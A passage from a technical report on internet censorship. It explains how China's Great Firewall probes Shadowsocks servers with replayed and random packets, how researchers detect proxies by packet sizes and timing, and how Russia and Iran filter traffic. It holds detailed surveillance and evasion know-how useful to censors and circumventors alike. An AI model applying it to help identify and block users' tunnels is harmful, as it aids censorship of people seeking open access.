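Across all its experiments, the team received 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses, all in China. More than 90% of the addresses belonged to the backbone networks of China Unicom and China Telecom. Unlike in the earlier study, more than three-quarters of the addresses sent more than one probe, but the most any address sent was 44.

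TCP timestamps show that these addresses did not belong to thousands of independent machines. A timestamp is a counter that a machine increases at a fixed rate and attaches to the packets it sends. The counter usually starts at a different value on each machine, so independent machines produce unrelated series. When the researchers plotted the probes' timestamps against arrival time, the points fell on a few straight lines, nearly all rising by 250 counts per second. The researchers could distinguish at least seven systems or processes, one of which sent the great majority of the probes.

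### What triggers a probe

Shadowsocks traffic looks random, so the researchers could imitate it with random data and vary one property at a time. In May 2020 their clients in Beijing opened connections to an American server and sent a single packet in each. The server accepted the connections but never replied. The GFW still probed it, so one packet from the client was enough to trigger probing. In the first 310 hours, 942,457 connections drew 4,821 probes, or about one for every 200 connections.

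The packets in this test ranged evenly from 1 to 1,000 bytes, but nearly all the packets that the GFW copied for use as probes were 160 to 700 bytes long. Within this range it favoured certain remainders after division by 16. If the remainder made no difference, each of the 16 possible values would account for about 6% of the copies. Instead, Alice and colleagues found this pattern among the exact copies:

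| Length of the copied packet | Most common remainders |
|---|---|
| 168–263 bytes | 9 (72% of copies) |
| 264–383 bytes | 9 (37%) and 2 (32%) |
| 384–687 bytes | 2 (96%) |

The researchers could not explain these remainders. Length is still a reasonable property to test, because Shadowsocks adds a few bytes and no padding, so its first packets are roughly as long as the web requests inside them. In a separate experiment, the team used software on the server to make a client split its opening data into smaller packets. Probing stopped within hours and resumed when they turned the software off.

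The GFW was also more likely to replay packets with higher entropy, though there was no sharp cut-off. It was almost four times as likely to replay a packet with an entropy of 7.2 bits per byte as one with 3.0. Because length limits entropy, a packet needs at least 148 bytes to reach 7.2, which may be one reason the GFW rarely replayed packets shorter than 160 bytes.

The GFW probed servers both inside and outside China. A Shadowsocks server that the researchers ran inside China received many probes when they connected to it from abroad. The later randomness test covered only connections that started in China.

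### Copies, altered copies and random strings

The GFW sent seven main types of probe. Five were copies of the first packet of a genuine connection, either exact or with certain bytes changed. The other two were random strings of particular lengths. The table numbers bytes from 0 and uses Alice and colleagues' labels.

| Type | Content | Which servers received it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Exact copy | All kinds |
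| R2 | Copy with byte 0 changed | All kinds |
| R3 | Copy with bytes 0–7 and 62–63 changed | Only servers that had answered earlier probes |
| R4 | Copy with byte 16 changed | Only servers that had answered earlier probes |
| R5 | Copy with bytes 6 and 16 changed | Only the Outline server, twice |
| NR1 | Random string of 7–9, 11–13, 15–17, 21–23, 32–34, 40–42 or 48–50 bytes | Only real Shadowsocks servers |
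| NR2 | Random string of 221 bytes | All kinds |

Sending an exact copy of an earlier connection's data tests whether the server recognises a repeat. If the server keeps no record of earlier connections, it treats the copy as genuine, fetches the same page again and sends it back encrypted. The prober cannot read the reply, but few other kinds of server would answer apparently random data with a long, random-looking reply.

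Some Shadowsocks servers detect and reject a repeat of an earlier connection's first packet. A copy with one byte changed passes this check. A Shadowsocks packet begins with a random value that the server needs for decryption, so changing byte 0 makes the rest decrypt to nonsense, and the server reacts as it would to a random string.

Changing byte 16 is more precise. Older versions of Shadowsocks could use stream ciphers, which encrypt data without checking that it arrives unaltered. If the opening random value occupies bytes 0 to 15, byte 16 is the first encrypted byte, and it specifies what kind of address follows. Altering it changes only that value. Only three of the 256 possible values are valid, so a strict server would reject about 99% of random values. One popular program, Shadowsocks-libev, ignored half of the bits in this byte, so 3 in 16 values were valid and it rejected about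 81%. A prober who tries enough values can therefore distinguish versions of the software.

The GFW sent its more specific probes only to servers that had already responded to other probes. While the American server in the random-data experiment stayed silent, it received only types R1, R2 and NR2. After 310 hours the researchers made it answer probers with random bytes, and types R3 and R4 soon began to arrive. This also explains why only the Outline server received R3 and R4 in the four-month experiment. The researchers' version of Outline had no protection against replays and so answered exact copies, while the Shadowsocks-libev servers did not answer them.

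The delay before a copy arrived ranged from 0.28 seconds to 570 hours, or almost 24 days. The GFW first replayed more than half of the copied packets within a minute, and more than three-quarters within 15 minutes. It replayed one packet 47 times. A censor can easily store a packet for weeks, but a server that relies on memory alone to detect copies would have to record every past connection and keep the records through restarts. Alice and colleagues therefore recommended that clients also include the time in their opening message, as VMess does, so that a server can reject old messages without remembering them.

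### Silence at 50 bytes, a reset at 51

The random strings carry no valid request, so their purpose must lie in how servers handle invalid data. Versions 3.0.8 to 3.2.5 of Shadowsocks-libev, used with a newer type of encryption, show how this can expose a server. The newer encryption attaches a 16-byte tag to each piece of data, which lets the receiver detect any alteration. With a 16-byte random value at the start, the opening of a connection consists of:

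- the random value (16 bytes)
- the encrypted length of the data that follows (2 bytes)
- a tag for that length (16 bytes)
- the encrypted data (at least 1 byte)
- a tag for the data (16 bytes)

The shortest possible opening message is therefore 16 + 2 + 16 + 1 + 16 = 51 bytes. When a prober sends 50 random bytes, the server waits for the rest without replying. When the prober sends 51, the server has enough to attempt decryption. The tag is wrong because the prober does not know the password, so the server immediately resets the connection. By comparing the two reactions, the prober learns the minimum length of the protocol's opening message without decrypting anything.

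Other kinds of server change their behaviour at other lengths. Many TLS servers close the connection after 5 or 11 bytes, the sizes of the headers they read first. *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies* (Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow, 2020) measured such thresholds for more than 400,000 servers. Only 30 had a threshold of 50 bytes, the same as two other Shadowsocks programs.

The GFW's random strings partly fit this explanation. Strings of 50 and 221 bytes fall on either side of the boundary in the example. The group of 48, 49 and 50 bytes would expose version 1.0.6 of Outline, which stayed silent below 50 bytes, sent a FIN at exactly 50 and sent a reset above that. Other groups straddle boundaries in servers that used the older ciphers. But the strings of 32 to 34, 40 to 42 and 221 bytes match no boundary in the programs Alice and colleagues tested. The GFW may have used these strings to estimate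 how often a server resets the connection, or to find other software.

One reset proves little, since any program might reject 51 random bytes. The evidence comes from how the server responds to probes of several lengths. Alice and colleagues suspect this is why the GFW sent a whole set of probes to a Shadowsocks server, a few each hour, whereas a single probe was enough to confirm a Tor bridge.

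### Why silence stands out

Frolov and colleagues found that a proxy that never reacts to probes is also conspicuous. They collected 433,286 combinations of address and port from traffic on a University of Colorado router, each with an active server that accepted their connections. They sent each one seven kinds of probe, including a web request, a TLS Client Hello and messages used by industrial equipment. Of these servers, 94% replied to at least one probe, and 88% replied to the TLS Client Hello.

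The remaining 26,021 servers had sent no data, so the researchers sorted them by when and how they closed the connection. Their rules for four of the five proxy protocols they studied picked out only ten servers, seven of which Psiphon confirmed were its own. The researchers put the false positive rate for these four protocols below 0.001%.

Random timeouts, which obfs4 used, did not help disguise a server. In the sample, 82% of servers used one of ten common timeouts, such as 30 or 60 seconds. A server that closed the connection after 74 seconds would match about 0.02% of the others.

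The exception was MTProto, the protocol Telegram's proxies use. Its servers neither replied nor closed the connection. The rules identified 3,144 servers in the Colorado sample, or about 0.7%, as MTProto, but few if any were Telegram proxies, so a censor who blocked them all would mostly block other services.

Silence is much more common among servers that nobody is known to use. Frolov and colleagues also tested 1.5 million address-and-port combinations found by scanning the internet at random. Only 1.2% replied with data, and more than 42% neither replied nor closed the connection, mostly because of firewalls. The Colorado sample is the better comparison for a censor who probes servers only after seeing a client connect. But it came from an uncensored American network, and people in China may contact a different mix of servers.

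In response, Psiphon's developers changed its servers in May 2019 to read indefinitely after a failed handshake. By the end of October, the developers of obfs4, Outline and Lantern had changed their servers to read until the client stopped sending, then close the connection some time later. This removed the telltale byte thresholds but left a timeout that a censor could still measure.

Outline added replay protection in February 2020. In September, its developers told Alice and colleagues that the GFW was still probing their servers intensively but had not blocked them since that year's changes. GFW Report's *A practical guide to defend against the GFW's latest active probing* also found that the latest releases of Outline and Shadowsocks-libev resisted the probes when users configured them properly.

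A proxy can also give probers a real reply. Frolov and Wustrow (2020) proposed *HTTPT*, a proxy that blends in with ordinary encrypted web servers, so probers cannot identify it by its failure to reply.

### Many probes, few blocks

Alice and colleagues used 63 machines in five countries as clients or servers from July 2019. The GFW probed many of the servers heavily but blocked only three. One of the three had been running for about 15 minutes and had received far fewer probes than servers that stayed reachable.

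The researchers offered two explanations for why the GFW blocked only three of their servers. One is that the probes may have failed to identify the Shadowsocks program that the researchers mainly used. All three blocked servers ran other Shadowsocks programs, which supports this, but many users reported that the GFW had also blocked servers running Shadowsocks-libev and Outline. The other is that the GFW may keep a list of suspected servers, with officials deciding when to act on it. Reports of blocking tended to cluster around politically sensitive dates, and the probing of Shadowsocks began just before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, according to a timeline by Wu and colleagues. One blocked server became reachable again after more than a week while still running Shadowsocks. The GFW had not probed it in the meantime, so a new check evidently did not lead to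 the unblocking.

To block a server, the GFW sometimes dropped packets from one port and sometimes from the whole address. In both cases it dropped only packets from the server to the client, whereas under the randomness test it dropped only packets from the client to the server.

### Probing since 2022

The GFW kept probing servers after it introduced the randomness test. To see how the two were related, the researchers who worked out the test's rules sent 14 kinds of payload from Beijing to two American servers in May and June 2022. Only one kind, a string of 200 random bytes, drew probes. One server received 141 probes from about 33,000 such connections and the other nearly 700 from about 169,000, or roughly one probe per 240 connections on each. Strings of 2 and 50 random bytes drew none, and neither did any payload that met one of the five exemptions from the randomness test.

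The probes had also changed, and were now random strings of 16, 64 or 256 bytes, in about equal numbers. In more than 99% of the trials in which the randomness test led to a block, the GFW had not probed the server beforehand.

If each connection had an independent 1 in 240 chance of triggering a probe, a server would have a 63% chance of being probed at least once after 240 connections and a 98% chance after 1,000. A busy proxy would soon trigger a probe, but a program that made a single long connection probably would not.

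Nobody appears to have published a comparable count since. A 2025 survey by Wendzel and colleagues and a 2026 study by Habib and colleagues still list active probing among the GFW's methods, but neither measured it.

The leaked files from Geedge Networks and MESA Lab provide some newer evidence. According to Lantern's summary, a monthly report from 2018 describes work on adding IPv6 scanning to the lab's own probing projects. Lantern also reports that the student's survey of Shadowsocks research puts the number of genuine connections needed to trigger probing at just over 13, with probes usually following within seconds. Lantern (2026) describes briefing slides that list probing techniques against OpenVPN and against four protocols that Frolov and colleagues had studied, so the slides may rest on published work too.

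In 2024, MESA Lab published VPNTracker, a method for finding VPN servers. According to Lantern (2026), the lab built it on its own internal data. The method looks for "stealth ports", which are open in real traffic but refuse or ignore probes. It also uses the error messages that servers return to queries in the wrong protocol, since servers from the same VPN company tend to return similar errors. A neural network then analyses which clients connect to which servers and ports. MESA Lab treats a server's failure to answer probes as a clue, as Frolov and colleagues had warned a censor could. A talk on VPNTracker presents it as a way for services such as Netflix and ChatGPT to detect users who disguise their location, which does not establish that the GFW uses it.

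Geedge also sells a firewall abroad, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. According to Lantern's summary of a 2025 report by the research group InterSecLab, the firewall's functions include active probing, and InterSecLab found documents on its deployment in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

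## Recognising tunnels by packet size and timing

A censor learns little from actively probing a server that reacts like thousands of others. It can still look for a tunnel in the sizes, directions and arrival times of the packets the server exchanges with its users, because tunnels tend to produce sequences that ordinary connections don't.

If a browser sends 517 bytes, the server answers with two 1,400-byte packets, and the browser then sends 80 bytes, researchers write the flow as (+517, −1400, −1400, +80), where the sign gives the direction. They record the times between packets separately. They use many flows of known type to build a classifier, a program that scores how closely a new flow resembles each type. The censor then chooses the threshold score at which the filter flags a flow. A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more tunnels, so a detection rate means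 little without its false positive rate.

Researchers at the University of Michigan and their partners tested three such signals on Merit, an American regional internet provider with about a million users. Merit gave them a copy of the traffic crossing a major router, so they could watch it without interfering. Few people in the United States need to evade censorship, so the researchers counted flagged flows from ordinary users as false alarms unless they found evidence otherwise.

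### A TLS handshake inside the tunnel

When someone opens an encrypted website through a proxy, the browser carries out a TLS handshake with the website, and the proxy wraps those packets in its own encryption. A direct connection would not normally contain a second handshake inside its encrypted channel, so an inner handshake suggests a tunnel. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) showed that a filter can detect this handshake without decrypting anything. A Client Hello is usually 200 to 550 bytes, and a reply with certificates is several thousand. Most proxies add only 20 to 60 bytes to each packet, so the pattern of sizes barely changes.

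The classifier applies two tests to the first 25 data packets and flags a flow only if it passes both:

- The first test sorts packets into four size groups and two directions, which gives eight kinds of packet and 8³ = 512 possible runs of three. It compares how often the most telling runs occur with their frequency in TLS and in other traffic.
- The second test merges consecutive packets in the same direction into bursts. It then measures how far the burst sizes lie from those of a typical handshake, with more tolerance for bursts that normally vary a lot.

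If the tunnel itself uses TLS, the program first removes the outer handshake. A censor can get the pattern from ordinary TLS connections, so it doesn't need examples of proxy traffic to build the classifier.

For 30 days from 16 March 2023, the researchers ran the detector on more than 110 million of Merit's flows and on their own proxy traffic, generated by visiting 1,000 popular websites. It detected 85% of Shadowsocks flows and 77% of VMess flows. For VLESS and Trojan, two proxy protocols that run over TLS, it detected 75% and 74%. It wrongly flagged 0.054% of ordinary TLS flows.

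These rates apply to a browser restricted to TLS 1.2. The TLS 1.3 handshake is shorter, so other traffic resembles it more often, and a classifier for it raised many more false alarms. When the browser could choose its TLS version, only 38% of flows used TLS 1.2, so a filter that targeted only those would catch about 30% of all proxied flows. That may be enough, because a browsing session produces hundreds of flows and a single detection can expose the server.

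The signal also weakens when a tunnel carries several connections at once and their packets interleave, which reduced detection to between 13% and 37%. A modified classifier detected 51% and 44% of flows from two tools that disguise packet sizes more heavily, but with more false alarms. Tunnels that carry no TLS traffic do not contain the inner handshake that this method detects.

The false alarms involved about 7,100 servers, many of them used for streaming, gaming and website delivery. Flows in no recognised protocol triggered false alarms 0.44% of the time, eight times the rate for TLS flows, but made up only 0.6% of the traffic. Testing only these flows for inner handshakes would have raised 3,218 false alarms in the month. Xue and colleagues therefore consider Shadowsocks and VMess especially exposed, since a censor could combine this test with one for randomness. They also warn that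 a national firewall with an error rate of even one in 2,000 would probably flag more ordinary connections than proxied ones.

### When the proxy answers before the website

A machine that receives data over TCP sends back a short acknowledgement. In a direct connection, the same server sends both the acknowledgement and the reply. Suppose the round trip to the server takes 100 milliseconds and the server needs 5 milliseconds to prepare its reply. The acknowledgement arrives after 100 milliseconds and the reply after 105.

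If a proxy takes the server's place and the website is another 60 milliseconds beyond it, the proxy still acknowledges the data after 100 milliseconds, but the reply takes 165 because it has to come from the website. The gap between acknowledgement and reply grows from 5 milliseconds to 65. This gap depends on the distance between the proxy and the website, so the filter can measure it from anywhere between the user and the proxy.

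In 2025, Xue, Stanley and colleagues turned this gap into a test in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*. The acknowledgement time is easy to read from the packets, but the reply time is harder because encryption hides which reply belongs to which request. Their program takes a few exchanges at a time and shifts the outgoing packets later in one-millisecond steps. The shift that best lines them up with the incoming packets is its estimate of the reply time.

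It then counts a gap of 15 milliseconds or more as large, which corresponds to a proxy and a website about 600 miles apart. The researchers estimated from visits to 5,000 websites that about 5% of gaps are large in direct connections, against about 50% in proxied ones. Each large gap therefore multiplies the evidence for a proxy by 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each small one by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Three large gaps in a row would multiply it by 1,000 if the gaps were independent, but they are not, and the researchers corrected for that.

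The researchers placed clients in Hong Kong, Chelyabinsk, Tokyo, Stockholm and Detroit, and proxies in Singapore, Amsterdam and Atlanta. With the threshold set to flag 1% of 102 million ordinary flows at Merit over ten days, the test detected about 20% of proxied flows. The rate was low because content delivery networks keep copies of popular sites close to most data centres, so many replies came from nearby. But one website visit opens dozens of flows, and the test flagged at least one in more than 70% of visits. The proxy protocol made almost no difference, except that obfs4, which adds random delays to hide its timing, became easier to detect because the delays widened the gap.

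The test assumes that one side sends requests and the other replies. Mail programs often don't follow this pattern. Connections to the usual port for encrypted mail made up less than 1% of the traffic but caused a third of the false positives, and exempting them cut the false positive rate to 0.6–0.7%. Other traffic without a regular exchange of requests and replies could also cause false positives.

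### The opening exchange of OpenVPN

The inner handshake and the early acknowledgement can expose many kinds of proxy. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for only one protocol, OpenVPN, which commercial VPN services use most. The filter looks for two features in the first 100 data packets of a flow.

One way a filter can recognise OpenVPN is by a byte pattern. Every OpenVPN packet carries a number for its message type, and the protocol defines only about ten types. The filter flags a flow that uses between four and ten different values in this position and doesn't repeat the two opening messages after the handshake. Some VPN services scramble their packets with a fixed key, but each type always becomes the same scrambled value, so the number of different values doesn't change.

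The other mark can be detected from packet sizes and order alone. OpenVPN confirms its handshake messages with small packets, all of the same length, which cluster at the start of a flow and then disappear. The filter divides the flow into groups of ten packets and checks for one to three of these confirmations in the first group, two to five in the second, and at most one in each group after the fifth. The pattern is still detectable inside an encrypted tunnel that doesn't pad its packets.

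If either mark appears, a second program probes the server, partly by testing for the kind of length threshold that exposed Shadowsocks. An OpenVPN server that requires a secret key closes the connection at once when it receives the complete opening message, but waits if the last byte is missing.

The system identified 1,718 of 2,000 plain OpenVPN flows (86%) and 34 of 41 configurations that VPN companies sold as disguised. Over eight days it also flagged 3,638 flows from Merit's ordinary users. The researchers found supporting evidence that 3,245 of these were OpenVPN, so at most 393, or 11% of the flags, were false alarms. Their upper bound on the false positive rate was a thousand times lower than that of earlier machine-learning methods.

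Much of this precision comes from the probes and from reading many packets from each flow. In a 45-minute sample of 221,534 flows, the filter without the probes flagged more than 62,000 flows when it read ten packets from each, and 322 flows when it read 200 packets from each. The researchers settled on 100 packets, which took a median of 7.9 seconds to collect.

### Detection in November 2026

*CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026), the most recent measurement, again examines the inner handshake. The researchers recorded about 12 million TLS connections at a regional American provider and compared them with proxy traffic from their own machines. They tested five proxy protocols, all inside TLS 1.3, and tuned the 2024 classifier on examples of proxy traffic.

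At a 1% false positive rate, it detected between 85.6% and 89.7% of proxy flows, depending on the protocol. At 5%, it detected more than 97%. The rates are higher than in 2024 partly because the threshold is much looser. A 1% false positive rate is about eighteen times that of the earlier study.

The researchers then shaped the proxy traffic so that its packets resembled those of ordinary TLS connections. Detection fell to about 3% at the same threshold, little better than the 1% that flagging flows at random would catch. A different classifier, trained on shaped traffic, detected 77% of shaped flows when its examples covered every variant of the shaping, but only 8% when they included neither the variant in use nor a close relative. A censor's success therefore depends heavily on obtaining the right examples. The proxy flows came from automated browsing between two test machines, so the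 figures may differ for real users in China or Russia.

In the same data, packet patterns could reveal not only the use of a tunnel but also which traffic belonged to a given server. From the first 20 data packets of a single connection, a simple classifier could tell a server's traffic from other TLS traffic with a median accuracy of 90%. With ten connections, accuracy exceeded 95% for nearly every server. The patterns changed little over three days. The test used equal numbers of flows from the server and from elsewhere, which made the task much easier than finding one server's traffic on a whole network.

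### Laboratory scores and real networks

Wails and colleagues found on campus traffic that false alarms outnumber real detections when a detector's targets are rare. They also tested whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory. An earlier team had detected obfs4 by the randomness of its packets and reported a 0.3% false positive rate on equal numbers of obfs4 and web flows. Wails and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and ran it on their campus traffic, which contained many more kinds of program. It still detected 98% of obfs4 flows, but its false positive rate rose to 6%.

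They also trained neural networks on only packet sizes and directions. The table shows what share of flags would be correct if one flow in 1,000 were circumvention traffic. Snowflake, another Tor tool, sends its data through volunteers' browsers using the same technology as video calls.

| Classifier | Detected | False positives | Correct flags at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness, laboratory test | 98% | 0.3% | 25% |
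| Randomness, campus traffic | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| Neural network, obfs4 | 100% | 0.29% | 26% |
| Neural network, Snowflake data | 100% | 0.006% | 95% |

If one flow in a million were a tunnel, nearly every flow that even the best of these tests flagged would be a false alarm. If one flow in 10,000 came from a VMess proxy, about 12% of the flows that the 2024 inner-handshake test flagged would be VMess traffic.

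The randomness classifier's false positive rate was 19% for flows to rarely used ports, three times its average. Such a filter would wrongly block unusual programs most often, and interrupting some of them may cause harm.

Judging servers by many flows removes most of these errors, and Wails and colleagues worked out how many flows a censor needs. Let *t* be the classifier's detection rate, *f* its false positive rate and *α* the chance of misjudging a server that the censor will accept. The censor flags a server if the share of its flows that look like circumvention is above the midpoint between *t* and *f*. A standard bound on random errors then gives

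flows needed per server = ln(4/*α*²) / (*t* − *f*)².

With *t* = 0.96, *f* = 0.0005 and *α* = one in a million, the minimum is 32 flows. The formula assumes that errors on different flows are independent, which is only roughly true, and the experiment included just 15 circumvention servers. The method also cannot classify a server with fewer flows than the minimum. A proxy for web browsing reaches 32 within minutes, but a server that receives one connection and keeps it open for a month may never do so.

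Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Wails and colleagues estimated that 50 graphics processors, costing about $250,000 in total, could classify every flow on a busy backbone link.

### What censors have deployed

The leaked files from Geedge Networks are the best evidence that a national filter can use packet sizes. Wu's original analysis, from September 2025, shows that the company also works for the governments of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. InterSecLab's study of its exports drew on more than 100,000 internal documents. *Geedge Networks Linked to China's Great Firewall Export* (Apostol, 2025) summarised that study the same month.

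For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They used quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads protocols to recognise similar equipment in the Great Firewall (GFW). According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, the device is one of the GFW's three known filtering systems. Hussain and colleagues report that the leaked code uses packet sizes and directions to identify circumvention tools.

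Together, these findings make it likely that China can block tunnels by packet size, but they don't show which rules its operators have switched on or how often those rules misclassify traffic.

The leak also contains MESA Lab's reading notes on the 2024 inner-handshake study. The Chinese text of the notes attributes its advice on false positive rates below 0.6% to the study, which singles out that range because 0.6% was the estimated false positive rate of the GFW's randomness test. Lantern (2026) instead takes the notes to mean that the lab considers such rates acceptable for the GFW. The notes are better evidence of the lab's interest in the method than of GFW policy. They also list the method's weaknesses, including the lack of any test on UDP or QUIC.

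Russia has officially adopted machine learning, though little is public about what its model does. TechRadar's *Russia turns to AI filters to hunt down VPNs in 2.2-billion-ruble crackdown* reports that Roskomnadzor spent 2.27 billion roubles on the project, citing government documents that Forbes Russia reviewed. The tool connects to the system that controls the TSPU devices, which Russia also uses to slow and cap connections. The documents class the tool as decision support and list 101 users. Dmitry Kuteynikov of the digital rights group RKS Global takes this to mean that, for now, the tool helps staff decide what to block.

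Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть решила, что вы используете VPN. И попробуйте теперь доказать обратное* ("The neural network decided that you use a VPN. Now try to prove otherwise"), stresses that nobody has independently confirmed the model's abilities and that Roskomnadzor has published no accuracy figures. He points out that the model could find recurring patterns offline and turn them into simple rules for the TSPU devices, which would take far less computing than running it on live traffic.

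Telecom sources told the newspaper Kommersant that traffic analysis algorithms misclassify 5% to 6% of traffic, which is the only error rate available. TechRadar doesn't specify whether this figure applies to the new tool, or whether it includes missed VPNs as well as false alarms. If all the errors were false alarms, the rate would be about a hundred times that of the inner-handshake test at Merit, and automatic blocking would disrupt many businesses. With so many errors, it would make sense for a person to check before blocking.

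TechRadar's *Russia's next tool to fight VPNs appears to be AI* describes a draft national plan, also reported by Kommersant, to block VPNs with 95% effectiveness. Russia's digital ministry says the current version doesn't contain this measure.

### The rest of the flow

Most of these classifiers examine only the start of a connection. The table converts their windows into the most data they could cover, assuming full 1,500-byte packets.

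| Test | Data packets it reads | At most |
|---|---|---|
| GFW randomness test | 1 | 1.5 kilobytes |
| TLS handshake inside a tunnel | 25 | 38 kilobytes |
| OpenVPN opening exchange | 100 | 150 kilobytes |
| Neural network for obfs4 | 500 | 750 kilobytes |
| Longest window that Wails and colleagues tried | 5,000 | 7.5 megabytes |

The timing test is a partial exception. It keeps measuring until it reaches a result or the connection ends, though it made half of its detections within the first 60 packets.

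Censors have good reasons to classify connections early. A filter that tracks every open connection needs less memory if it can stop tracking each one after a few packets, and blocking early stops most of the forbidden data. Handshakes, which provide much of the signal, also come first. For these reasons, Hussain and colleagues shape only the first 20 data packets and do not study detection later in the flow.

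Much less is known about classifiers that use total volume or duration. In their OpenVPN study, Xue and colleagues mention several earlier systems that used the length of a connection to recognise VPNs. Those systems classified a flow only after it had ended, so they are of limited use to a censor who wants to stop it. Most of their developers also trained and tested them on the same artificial data set, which had similar amounts of VPN and other traffic, so their scores are a poor guide to performance on real networks.

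Wails and colleagues found one hint that longer flows are easier to detect. Their neural network detected Snowflake's data connections better than anything else, and they note that these connections last much longer than most UDP flows, which a classifier can learn. But they recorded only the first 5,000 packets or 60 seconds of each flow, whichever came first, so a two-minute transfer and a two-week one would have looked much the same in their data.

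TechRadar lists session length among the features the Russian tool examines, while Antipov says only that such a model could use duration and the ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic.

A classifier that requires final totals must wait for a connection to end, but a filter with a simple limit can act during the transfer, once the connection has lasted, say, an hour or carried 10 gigabytes. It is hard to choose a limit that ordinary backups, video streams and company networks seldom reach. None of the studies at Merit measured how many ordinary flows would exceed such a limit, and neither did Wails or Hussain and their colleagues.

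## Iran: letting through only known protocols

Iran has several times used allowlisting, in which its filter recognises a few approved protocols (three in 2020) and slows or drops everything else. A new tunnelling tool therefore fails even if nobody has studied it. Detecting tunnels directly requires some knowledge of them, such as how random their first packets look or how their servers react to a probe. The GFW's exemption rules were a milder form of allowlisting, because they passed any first packet with enough readable text.

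### A border that the state controls

Iranian internet providers are mostly private companies, but they have to buy their international connections from gateways that the government controls (Anderson, *Dimming the Internet*, 2013). There are two such gateways. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries the vast majority of the traffic, according to Madory's *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026). IPM, a research institute that provided the country's first connection in the 1990s, mainly serves universities. Iran has also built a National Information Network, designed to keep domestic services running when international connections are cut.

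Aryan, Aryan and Halderman (2013), in *Internet Censorship in Iran*, located the blocking on this path. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The researchers requested a blocked page repeatedly, raising the counter's starting value by one each time. The block page first appeared when the request could just reach the last machine before the border. When they traced routes to 3,160 addresses in 13 neighbouring countries, every route they could see left Iran through that machine. Lookups of blocked domains failed at the same point.

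### Throttling before the 2013 election

Iran slowed unrecognised traffic before it began dropping it. Aryan and colleagues measured the slowdown in April and May 2013, ahead of the presidential election on 14 June. They used one machine, connected through a major Iranian provider, to download a file from a server abroad. The download should have taken 96 seconds at the line's full speed. They repeated it over several protocols and scrambled some transfers with a fixed key, which made the protocol unrecognisable without changing the underlying file or the server.

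| Transfer | Result |
|---|---|
| HTTP | 85% of the line's capacity |
| HTTPS | 89% |
| Remote login (SSH) | 15% |
| Scrambled SSH | Fell to near zero after about 60 seconds; never finished |
| Scrambled HTTP | Similar to scrambled SSH |
| SSH, scrambled SSH and scrambled HTTP, shortly after the election | 82% on average |

Plain HTTP ran at nearly full speed, while scrambled HTTP stalled even though it matched no forbidden protocol. The researchers therefore concluded that the filter was slowing whatever it did not recognise. SSH, which identifies itself in readable text, was slow but usable. At 15% of capacity, a file that takes 96 seconds at full speed would take almost 11 minutes. This suggests that the filter slowed a recognised but disfavoured protocol less than traffic it could not identify.

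The packet recordings suggested that the filter achieved this by discarding packets. TCP interprets a lost packet as a sign of congestion and sends more slowly, so a filter that drops a small share of packets can leave the rest of the slowing to the sender. A standard approximation for classic TCP is

speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √loss rate).

With 1,460 bytes of data per packet and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, losing one packet in 10,000 limits a TCP connection to about 14 megabits per second. Losing one in 100 limits it to 1.4 megabits per second, however fast the line is. Newer versions of TCP react differently to loss, but by this estimate a filter can cripple a large transfer by dropping a small share of its packets.

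These results are precise but come from a very small sample. The researchers could not tell whether other providers slowed the same protocols, and they located the machine that blocked websites but not the one that dropped these packets.

### Telling throttling from congestion

A connection may be slow because it is busy. Wendzel and colleagues point out that a legitimate change of route can also lower speed and increase packet loss. They suggest comparing speeds to the same destination over time, or watching a long-lasting flow for a sudden change.

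Anderson made the historical comparison nationwide, using speed tests that Iranian users ran between 2010 and early 2013. The test came with a popular file-sharing program and sent data as fast as possible for ten seconds between the user and a server abroad. In January 2013 it produced 2,925 usable results from 2,158 Iranian addresses. Anderson kept only each user's fastest test of the day, which biased the data against finding throttling, then took the national median.

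The median download speed fell by 77% between 30 November 2011 and 15 August 2012, and by 69% between 4 October and 22 November 2012. The second period began during protests over the collapse of the currency. Anderson also flagged eight or nine shorter episodes, some of which were probably false alarms.

The main evidence against congestion was the round-trip time. On a congested link, packets wait in a router's queue. A full one-megabyte queue in front of a 10-megabit-per-second link adds 0.8 seconds to the round trip. Congestion should therefore have lengthened round trips as it lowered speeds, but round-trip times showed no such relationship during the two long slowdowns.

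Damaged cables should also lengthen round trips, because traffic has to take a longer route. In October 2012, during the second slowdown, an attack on a gas pipeline damaged a link through Turkey. Speeds dipped only slightly further and round trips took marginally longer, which gave Anderson an example of the effects of a real failure.

Another check was less conclusive. If the state imposed one low speed limit on everyone, differences between providers should shrink. Absolute differences did shrink, but relative differences often stayed large. Throttling can also look like congestion in the round-trip test, because a throttle that delays packets instead of dropping them creates its own queue.

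Anderson's speed tests covered thousands of users but only one kind of ordinary transfer, so they could not detect throttling of a single protocol. A ten-second test would also have ended before the stall that Aryan and colleagues saw after a minute in their 2013 experiment.

### The protocol filter of 2020

Shortly before the parliamentary elections of 21 February 2020, Iran introduced a filter that dropped unrecognised traffic outright. Bock, Fax and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Evading Censorship-in-Depth*, tested it from six vantage points spread across Iran, on both home and business networks. Their servers stood in five countries and belonged to three cloud companies. The filter behaved the same way on every path, and it worked as follows:

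1. It ignored UDP, and it ignored TCP connections to every port except 53, 80 and 443. These are the standard ports for domain lookups (DNS), HTTP and HTTPS.
2. On these ports, it examined the first two packets in which the client sent data.
3. If either packet matched its pattern for DNS, HTTP or HTTPS, it left the connection alone. Any of the three protocols could pass on any of the three ports.
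4. If neither packet matched, it dropped the second packet and everything the client sent after it on that connection. Packets from the server still arrived, but the client could not acknowledge them.
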